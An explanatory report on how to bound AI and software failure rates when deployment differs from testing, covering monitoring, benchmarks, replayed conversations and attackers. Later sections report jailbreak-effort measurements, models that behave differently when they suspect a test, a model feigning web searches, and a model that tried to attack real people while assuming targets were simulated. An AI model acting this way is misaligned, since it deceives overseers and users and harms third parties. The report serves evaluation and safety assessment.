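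According to Salako and colleagues, the case for reusing evidence in a new environment is strongest when engineers have deliberately made the test environment harder, by increasing the share of demands that strain known limits of the hardware while keeping the mix within each type of demand the same. The failure rate should then be lower in use than in testing, whatever its exact value. If engineers instead choose the harder demands from experience with earlier software, they can claim only that the expected failure rate is lower, since this particular system may have different weaknesses. When a commercial product moves to a new use, evidence that the new environment has fewer of the inputs that usually cause trouble is weaker still.

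The case for reusing evidence can be stronger when the change is to the system itself. Adding an independent safety monitor should leave only a subset of the old failures, and fixing known defects usually helps. The remaining doubt should reflect how often similar changes have made systems worse. An assessor who knew of 20 comparable changes, two of them harmful, would have some basis for being about 90% confident that a new change would do no harm.

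Zhao and colleagues warn against relying on disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, as a quicker way to find out which conditions are hard for a vehicle. Disengagements are more frequent events, but drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss real danger, and their alertness changes as the software improves.

Waymo's results suggest that human crash rates can be a poor guide to where its vehicles will have more crashes. Human drivers have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles, so an assessor could have been very confident that Waymo's vehicles would do no worse in Los Angeles. But Waymo's rate is higher there, at 0.86 compared with 0.67 in San Francisco. The difference could be chance, but if crashes are independent and the software was equally good in both cities, the probability that Los Angeles is really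 no worse is only about 10%.

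## Can monitoring after deployment show that the claim still holds?

Once a system is in use, its operator can check whether conditions are inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether the mix of inputs has changed, and whether the failure rate has risen. Only the last check tests the claim directly. A train's obstacle detector can fail more often in ordinary weather because its lens is scratched, and a speech recogniser can get more male users and still keep its failure rate under the claimed limit.

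| What the operator checks | Needs correct answers? | A problem the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions are inside the ODD | No | A scratched lens in good weather |
| The mix of inputs is unchanged | No | New diagnostic criteria for the same symptoms |
| The failure rate is within the limit | Yes | A rise too small or too recent to detect |

To measure a failure rate, the operator needs labels, which are the correct answers for inputs from actual use. Labels often arrive late or never. A passenger may correct a misheard destination within seconds, but a hospital may need days to establish whether a patient had an infection. If a train passes an undetected object without hitting it, there may be no record of the failure. The ISO draft requires re-tests after release, and these also depend on labels.

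### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic, a maker of hospital record software, developed a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan over about ten months.

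Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan the AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%.

These were ordinary adult inpatients, so a check of the ODD would probably have found nothing wrong. The researchers could measure the failures only because they later identified the sepsis cases from hospital records. The result also depended on what they counted as a success. The AUC rose to 0.80 when they included scores from up to three hours after sepsis began, but a warning is less useful once sepsis has started.

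The system can also distort the labels. If an alert leads doctors to treat a patient early, that patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the useful alert will then look like a false one. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that an effective model should change the world it makes predictions about, so some shift is a sign that the model works.

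### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Checking the ODD requires measurable limits. For a self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define heavy rain as at least 0.77 cm an hour and the densest of five fog levels as visibility under 60 metres. A Bayesian network then turns current readings into a confidence estimate for the car's object detector. They also use a program to refine the limits from simulated drives, but the published rules conflict. With the same light and visibility, a car travelling at 60 km/h in dry weather is outside the ODD under one rule and inside it under another.

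An out-of-distribution detector typically scores how much an input differs from the training data and flags it if the score is above a threshold, so that the system can slow down or hand over to a person. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show why this differs from checking the ODD. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that was in its training data, because of how the developers trained the model. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data could fail to flag that last sign, because it resembles the training data.

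Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, and one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among a million inputs, it will flag 950 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 familiar ones, so more than 98% of its flags are false. It will also miss 50 unfamiliar inputs. If the system fails on all of those, they add 0.00005 to the failure rate, which is half of a 1-in-10,000 limit.

The 95% figure depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers used, and nobody has an operational profile for unexpected inputs. The detector also checks inputs one at a time, so it can't detect a change in how often familiar ones appear. In the cat-and-dog example, a sudden increase in dogs would change the failure rate without producing any unusual photographs. Detecting that change requires comparing whole samples, as in the two-sample tests described earlier.

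Out-of-distribution detection is therefore better evidence about how a system handles some unusual inputs than about its failure rate. Hodge and colleagues treat it as one part of a safety case, alongside a plan for responding to the detector's alerts.

### Checking the failure rate as often as you like

An operator who has labels will want to check the failure rate every day, but an ordinary confidence bound is not valid for repeated checks, just as it is not valid for the repeated tests described earlier. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated checking with a bound meant to be wrong 10% of the time, and the share of false alarms soon exceeded 10%.

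Their own test uses two bounds. U is an upper confidence bound on the failure rate before deployment, and L_t is a lower bound on the average failure rate over the first t labelled inputs in use. The operator raises an alarm when

L_t > U + tolerance

L_t is built to hold at every t at once. If L_t has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, and U has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. The guarantee requires the inputs to be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

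The test does not raise an alarm for harmless shifts. In one experiment, a classifier trained on clean handwritten digits received distorted ones, and the test was set to detect a rise of ten percentage points in the failure rate. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered an alarm, although this distortion arguably matters least to a human reader.

Timans and colleagues use a version that is easier to calculate by hand. It works like a series of bets against the claim. Let r be the limit on the failure rate, and let z_i be 1 if the system fails on input i and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and after t inputs has

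M_t = Π [1 + λ(z_i − r)]

where λ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1/r. The operator raises an alarm when M_t reaches 1/δ. If the failure rate never exceeds r, no bet is favourable on average, and the probability of ever turning 1 unit into 1/δ is at most δ.

The ticket machine's limit is 5%. If δ is also 5%, the alarm comes when the money reaches 20 units. With λ at 1.053, each failure doubles the money and each success multiplies it by 0.947. Five failures in a row would bring it to 32 and trigger the alarm, while five failures among 20 requests would bring it to only about 14.

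### How long detection takes

If the actual failure rate is R_Q, the average number of requests before an alarm is roughly

ln(1/δ) / [R_Q ln(1 + λ(1 − r)) + (1 − R_Q) ln(1 − λr)]

as long as the denominator, the average growth in the logarithm of the money, is positive.

| Actual failure rate | Requests before an alarm |
|---|---|
| 20% from the start | about 31 |
| 10% from the start | about 145 |
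| 10%, after 500 requests at 3% | about 910 |
| 6% from the start, with λ reduced to 0.21 | about 3,000 |

A small rise takes far longer to detect than a large one. With 500 labelled requests a quarter, as in the model declaration, an increase to 6% would take about a year and a half to detect. With the larger bet, monitoring might never detect it, because the money would shrink on average.

The third row shows that a good record delays the alarm, because the bettor has lost nearly everything by the time the system gets worse. Timans and colleagues' approximate bound on the delay also grows with the time before the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every input and raises an alarm when any test does. The guarantee then becomes an average of at least 1/δ inputs before a false alarm. An operator who wants that average to be at least 10,000 requests would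 set the threshold at 10,000 units. A rise to 10% would then take about 450 requests to detect, however long the system had worked well.

The sepsis model shows how quickly this can work when labels are available. Suppose a hospital had required the model to miss no more than half of all cases. With a 67% miss rate and a well-chosen bet, the alarm would have come after about 51 cases. Michigan had about eight cases a day, so a week's outcomes would have been enough.

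The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the claim still holds. To show that, the operator needs an upper bound on the failure rate. If the recogniser fails on 15 of 500 requests sampled at random in a quarter, the 95% upper bound is about 4.6%, which supports the 5% claim for that quarter. Timans and colleagues explain that a reversed bet can confirm that a failure rate is below a limit, but that conclusion applies to the future only if the distribution stops changing.

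### Using a few labels and many unlabelled inputs

When labels are expensive, a second model can be used to estimate the error rate, and a small labelled sample can correct that estimate. Suppose a language model flags 10% of the answers in a large unlabelled sample as wrong. In a smaller labelled sample, it flags 8%, but 11% are actually wrong. The corrected estimate is 10% + (11% − 8%) = 13%. This estimate is unbiased even if the second model is inaccurate, as long as both samples come from the same distribution. A more accurate second model makes the estimate more precise.

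*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. The monitor received one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the average failure rate passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and a version using only labelled inputs at about step 800, while a version with no labels never raised one. In a test on a question-answering language model, the failure rate passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the version using only labelled inputs at about step 530.

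The savings are modest for 15 times as many unlabelled inputs. The main experiments also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen every delay. Zhang and colleagues show that the unlabelled inputs can even make detection slower, because they reduce the variance of each estimate but widen its possible range, which weakens the bound. The second model has to be accurate enough to make up for that.

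### Why unlabelled data are not enough

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new distribution from unlabelled data without making assumptions about the shift. Even knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift is not enough without knowing which it is.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs. In testing, 10% of patients had flu. Of the patients with flu, 90% coughed, and so did 10% of those without it. The classifier's failure rate was therefore 10%, and 18% of all patients coughed. At a new hospital, half of all patients cough.

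| Possible explanation | What stays the same | Patients with flu | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flu outbreak (label shift) | How often people with and without flu cough | 50% | 10% |
| More patients referred for coughs (covariate shift) | How likely a cough is to mean flu | about 26% | about 26% |

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish an acceptable classifier from one that is wrong a quarter of the time. Testing a few dozen patients with coughs for flu would show which case holds.

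Monitoring without labels relies on an assumption that labels would let the operator check. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep adjusting themselves during use, and Zhang and colleagues describe how its label-free version works. The operator flags inputs on which a signal such as the model's uncertainty is high. If 15% of inputs in use are flagged, and flags on correct answers made up 4% of inputs in testing, then the failure rate is at least 11%. This holds only if any increase in the share of inputs that are falsely flagged is no larger than the share that are unflagged failures. A foggy lens could make a model uncertain about answers that are still right, and the operator would then overestimate the failure rate.

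*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) also tracks how many inputs in deployment have an estimated error above a threshold. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method's guarantee depends on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy). The model may be least well calibrated after the kind of shift that the operator wants to detect.

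### Certifying accuracy or declining

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) proposed a more cautious approach in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*. An algorithm receives labelled data from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new one. It either returns a classifier with a guarantee of low error on the new inputs or declines to return one. To prevent the algorithm from always declining, the definition requires it to accept with high probability when the new inputs come from the training distribution.

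Suppose a machine part is safe below some temperature and unsafe above it, but nobody knows the exact limit. All the labelled parts below 98 degrees were safe and all those above 102 were unsafe. All rules that fit these data agree outside the range from 98 to 102. If 1% of new parts are in that range, any such rule is wrong on at most 1% of them, apart from sampling error. If 30% of new parts are in that range, the algorithm should decline.

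This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the approach assumes that one simple rule gives the right answers, at least approximately, in both places. The flu example has no such rule. The paper's algorithms cover rules such as a single flat boundary between two classes or a decision tree, and they require training inputs from a known distribution such as a Gaussian. A camera image classifier meets neither condition. For such systems, the idea is probably most useful for its option to decline, which most accuracy estimates lack.

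### Updating a safety argument while the system runs

Safety arguments usually contain more than one failure rate, and some researchers want to update confidence in each part as evidence arrives. Two proposals from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany use subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With a successes and b failures,

belief = a/(a + b + 2), disbelief = b/(a + b + 2), uncertainty = 2/(a + b + 2)

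*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. The detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.66%) in testing, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. Herd and colleagues then added uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data. In a driving simulator, a program checked each frame, recorded a violation if the detector missed at least half the nearby cones, and updated the opinion after every ten frames. Belief rose slowly over frames without violations and fell at once when there were violations.

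They chose this asymmetry for safety and acknowledge that it departs from Bayesian updating, so the resulting belief is not a probability that the claim is true. The violation threshold is also far looser than the claim. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and belief in its performance would keep rising. The program could count missed cones only because the simulator supplied their true positions, which a car on a real road would not have.

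*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate opinion for each situation, such as a rainy night. It suggests gathering some of the evidence in shadow mode, in which a component runs in a vehicle without controlling it. If the weather is uncertain, one observation can count as 0.8 of a clear-weather result and 0.2 of a foggy one. The paper tests the method on an object detector, using labelled images from an existing collection of American driving scenes.

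| Situation | People in the images | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% (estimate from 5 detections) |

The overall figure hides a serious weakness in fog, although 22 people are too few to measure it well, and the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%. Herd, Kelly and Trapp also report that combining the separate figures for each situation gives about 21 times as much uncertainty as pooling all the results, as if there had been only about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. That increase is hard to justify when the mix of situations stays the same, because the pooled share already estimates the overall rate, and dividing independent observations into groups does not make them less informative. The separate figures are useful when the mix changes, because the operator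 can reweight them.

Another limitation for monitoring is that the method never discounts old evidence, as Herd, Kelly and Trapp acknowledge. If the share detected in clear daytime conditions fell from 65% to 40%, the estimate would still be about 60% after another 1,000 observations. An operator could discount old results, which would make the estimate more uncertain, or run a sequential test alongside the method.

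### Learning the profile from a fleet

Monitoring the mix of inputs becomes much more useful when the failure rate in each class is known and stable, because the operator can then recalculate the overall rate without new labels. A single vehicle would learn its operational profile slowly, so Haensel and colleagues pool records from a whole fleet. If earlier records include o_i inputs of class i out of O in total, and new ones include u_i out of U, the updated frequency is

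q_i = (o_i + u_i) / (O + U)

To minimise the estimated risk for a fixed number of tests, the manufacturer should make the number in each class roughly proportional to the square root of the class's frequency. A class that is four times as common as another then gets about twice as many tests.

Haensel and colleagues simulated a fleet that moved from one city to another, and divided driving situations into 200 classes. Adding a fixed number of tests in each cycle kept the estimated risk lower than adding none, but the estimate still eventually exceeded the limit. Adding more tests whenever the estimate came close kept it below the limit. They calculated all the failure rates by assuming that the tests had no failures, so the experiment shows how to allocate tests but not whether the vehicles would have been safe.

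Pooling also makes the profile slow to reflect a new city. Suppose a class made up 1% of a million earlier records and makes up 10% of driving in the new city. After 100,000 records from the new city, the class makes up only 1.8% of the pooled profile. A manufacturer making a claim about that city should keep a separate profile for it and use the pooled one only until the city has enough records.

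## What can be claimed when users are adversaries or uses cannot be listed?

A fleet's records are useful because next month's driving will probably resemble last month's. Past frequencies are a much worse guide when attackers choose inputs to cause failures. They are also less reliable for a general-purpose language model, because people keep finding new uses for it.

### Attackers who know what fails

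An attacker's inputs depend on the system, so the deployment distribution Q shifts towards inputs that make the system fail. Testers therefore cannot sample Q in advance.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to one in a million prompts from a large collection of attack prompts. An assessor who tries 4,603 of them at random will almost certainly see no failure, and can correctly report a 99% upper confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. An attacker who uses a program to try a million has about a 63% chance of finding a prompt that works, and can then post it online. If 1% of all requests then use that prompt, the chatbot fails on at least 1% of requests, ten times the bound.

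The bound was right for prompts drawn at random from the collection, but attackers don't choose at random once they know one that works. That prompt's share has grown at least 10,000-fold, so the class-ratio rule from the reactor example gives a bound above 100%. Guarantees over nearby distributions don't help either, because nothing keeps an attacker's inputs near the tested ones. If the developer blocks the prompt, attackers will look for another.

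An operator can still make a claim about all traffic by limiting the share that comes from attackers. If ordinary users experience a failure rate of at most 0.1% and attacks make up at most 0.5% of requests, the overall failure rate is at most 0.6%, even if every attack succeeds. That bound is good enough for a ticket machine but not much use for a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, because a single successful attack could matter more than the average failure rate.

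### Counting attackers instead of prompts

A statistical claim about attacks can cover a stated population of attempts, each made with a stated amount of effort. Suppose a developer recruits 59 people by a documented procedure and gives each of them ten hours and the access an ordinary customer has. If they work independently and all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of people recruited this way would succeed under the same conditions.

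The claim does not extend to people with 100 hours, a better attack program or a copy of the model. It also gives only weak assurance against many attackers of the kind it does cover. A system that 1% of them could break would pass this test 55% of the time, but if 500 of them tried independently, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would succeed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured effort directly by timing how long its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, that time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind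 of bypass.

That increase is progress against casual misuse, since few people will spend hours on an attack. But it applies only to particular testers with the methods they had at the time, and someone who copies a published jailbreak needs only seconds.

### Benchmark prompts and real use

Most users of language models are not attackers, but an assessor still has to find out what those users ask. The usual evidence is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method. Few benchmarks use prompts sampled from actual use.

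To measure the mismatch between benchmarks and real work, *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks with all 1,016 occupations in a US classification, and found that agent development concentrates on programming. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, cite an estimate that topics like maths and coding take up 39.7% of benchmarking effort, while the related occupations account for 3.5% of US jobs.

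Job shares also differ from a usage profile. Tutoring students and modifying software are the two most common work activities in Anthropic's data on its Claude models, so a benchmark weighted by jobs would include too little programming for current Claude users.

A benchmark on the right topic can still have prompts that differ from those users send. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchBrowser* that a "poetry" benchmark may include no haikus. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, found that 18.5% of benchmarks relied entirely on multiple-choice questions, which few users send to a chatbot. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting.

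Even identical prompts can give different results in testing and in use. Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets programs send it prompts directly, while most people use a website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by sending the same prompts both ways to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings and adding versions of the hidden instructions that chatbots receive did not reliably remove the gap.

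The researchers could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so they do not attribute the gap to any one cause. Whatever the cause, reweighting can't correct the gap, because the prompts were the same and only the failures differed.

### How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of employees, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

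The previous models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed a different pattern. Both averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra leads Fable by 166 to 164 on the whole index but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An index score therefore doesn't determine how well a model will do on a particular employer's mix of tasks.

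Epoch's own result is also limited, because the October test had only 11 tasks and a few unusual ones could move an average by several points (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a different selection of tasks, which has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology.

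Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced models to matter most, and criticise benchmarks that choose fields by share of GDP. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Either choice can be sensible for tracking progress, but neither shows how often each kind of task will occur when people use a particular product.

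### Taking task weights from usage data

To build tests from real queries, Wan and colleagues collected about 4.5 million public conversations with chatbots and matched them to 2,087 work activities, such as writing computer code. In a hand-checked sample of 50 matches, 91% were correct. They found at least 50 suitable queries for only 143 activities (7%) and built a test for each of those activities.

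For other activities, a language model played a worker and wrote the queries. On 20 activities with both real and synthetic queries, ten models ranked similarly on the two kinds, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean the same order). This is moderate support for using synthetic queries to compare models. It doesn't show that synthetic queries give the right failure rates, because the tests score each answer against another model's.

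An assessor could weight each activity's failure rate by its share of use, but the 143 activities account for only 31.3% of the Claude usage that Anthropic could match to an activity. If a model failed on 5% of queries in each of the 143, its failure rate over all the matched usage could be anywhere from 1.6% to 70%. The weighting also assumes that the queries within each activity resemble those of Claude's users, but they come from other chatbots.

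The weights also change over time. *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (Ifeng (凤凰网), 2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's usage figures, reports that personal use makes up about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. On 14 April, just before the US tax deadline, Claude had eight times as many conversations about tax as on an average day in May. If total traffic was similar, a zero-failure bound from conversations sampled in May could be about eight times too low for that day.

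### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI sampled real uses instead of listing them. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. The share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour is its predicted rate after release.

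Because the sample is random, an assessor doesn't need a complete list of uses. The method still assumes that the next model's users will send a similar mix of messages, and that the replay reproduces the conditions in which the model will run. The sample also left out business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so the method doesn't cover them.

The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the method could be compared with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54% of the time.

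For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did almost as well as the replay method. This simpler forecast was more accurate for nine of the 20 kinds, and the replay method was not better on average. The replay method did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Sampling error can't plausibly explain this, since even two cases in 100,000 replies would give a 95% upper bound of only 6.3 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

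Tool use is particularly hard to test because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, a second model simulated the tools' responses. A third model, used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, at first picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had access to the original code, past tool responses and other records, that rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

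Outsiders rarely have such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a few labs hold most of the data on real use and that public datasets lean towards casual use. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with each of three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside assessor could use public data to find common kinds of failure, but could hardly use them to support a tight bound.

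### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A replay of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. If the replay contains no such failures, the 95% upper bound on their rate is three per million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. A prompt that produced a harmless reply may have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. They measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability p, for every test prompt and use the results to forecast the highest p in a much larger set of prompts.

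The forecast uses a pattern common among extreme values. Let p be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, and define a score ψ = −ln(−ln p). For large n,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where a and b come from a straight-line fit to the ten highest scores in the test. If p is written as 10^(−k), every tenfold increase in n multiplies k by the same factor. In the invented example below, that factor is 2/3.

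| Number of prompts | k | Chance that the worst prompt produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes little compute but doesn't count the same instructions worded differently.

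The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. In the experiments, one language model wrote all the prompts for a substance from a fixed instruction and never adjusted them based on what had worked. The forecasts therefore describe many attackers who don't learn from earlier attempts. They also lack a confidence level, and Jones and colleagues suggest adding estimates of uncertainty.

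Williams and colleagues propose another way to measure rare failures, by oversampling risky conversations and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. This requires an efficient way to produce the failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods of generating realistic examples of a chosen behaviour, and no earlier training method beat a simple baseline. The baseline collects examples by ordinary sampling and trains the model on them, so it has few examples to train on when the behaviour is extremely rare.

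### Models that suspect a test

Ordinary software behaves the same in a test as in use if it gets the same inputs in the same state. A language model can pick up cues, such as an exam-style question, that a prompt comes from a test, and may then behave differently. A test set could match real use in topic, length and format and still contain such cues.

Williams and colleagues measured how visible they are. One copy of GPT-5.2 produced the conversations, and others looked for signs of testing.

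| Conversations | Classified as a test when a model was asked | Model reasoned explicitly that it was being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests |
| Replayed conversations | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use | Within a factor of 2.6 of real use |

The first column is in effect the classifier two-sample test described earlier. Conventional tests fail it almost completely, while replayed conversations do much better because real users wrote them.

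Newer models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) cites a stricter measure from Anthropic, which requires signals inside the model to link its awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met this measure in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

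To correct a failure rate measured in testing, an assessor needs to know how often the model suspects a test, both in testing and in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test cases but only 5% of real cases, and misbehaves 0.1% of the time when suspicious and 2% otherwise. The measured failure rate would be 0.18%, while the rate in real use would be 1.9%. If the test had found no failures, the class-ratio rule would multiply the upper bound on the failure rate by 0.95/0.04, or about 24, because the model is unsuspicious in 95% of real cases but only 4% of test cases. If the model suspected a test in every test case, the results would provide no evidence about its behaviour when unsuspicious.

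A model can also be wrong when it suspects that a situation is simulated. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real. An assessor estimating a failure rate should therefore count such failures, because the same mistaken reasoning can occur in use.

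### Can each product have its own profile?

One response is to make claims about a product rather than a model, since profiles differ between products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on a study of 207,049 research sessions, in which data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A single profile for both products would fit neither, but each has its own records to sample from.

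Narrow products are easier still. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers could simulate 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations found faulty tool calls before any customer did. But 100 conversations without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 3% for the simulated mix, at 95% confidence. The developers also replaced tools that change data with imitations, so the real ones went untested, and relied on results from actual customers to decide what to deploy.

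The opposing view is that a profile goes out of date too quickly, partly because the model itself changes what people do. Jones and colleagues expect users to take models into new settings as abilities improve. Wan and colleagues estimate that Claude usage is low for 79% of the tasks on which language models could already save workers substantial time, which leaves plenty of room for new uses that past records barely contain. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the service then. They warn against treating their results as evidence about models with major new abilities.

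Uses missing from the records matter more when the claimed failure rate is low. If 2% of next month's conversations are of a kind absent from the records, a cautious assessor has to add two percentage points to the bound. A shop's chatbot with a 5% limit on wrong answers can still meet that limit, and its operator can sample again every month. But with the same 2% missing, a developer cannot show that a new model causes serious harm in fewer than one in a million conversations, however many old conversations it replays.
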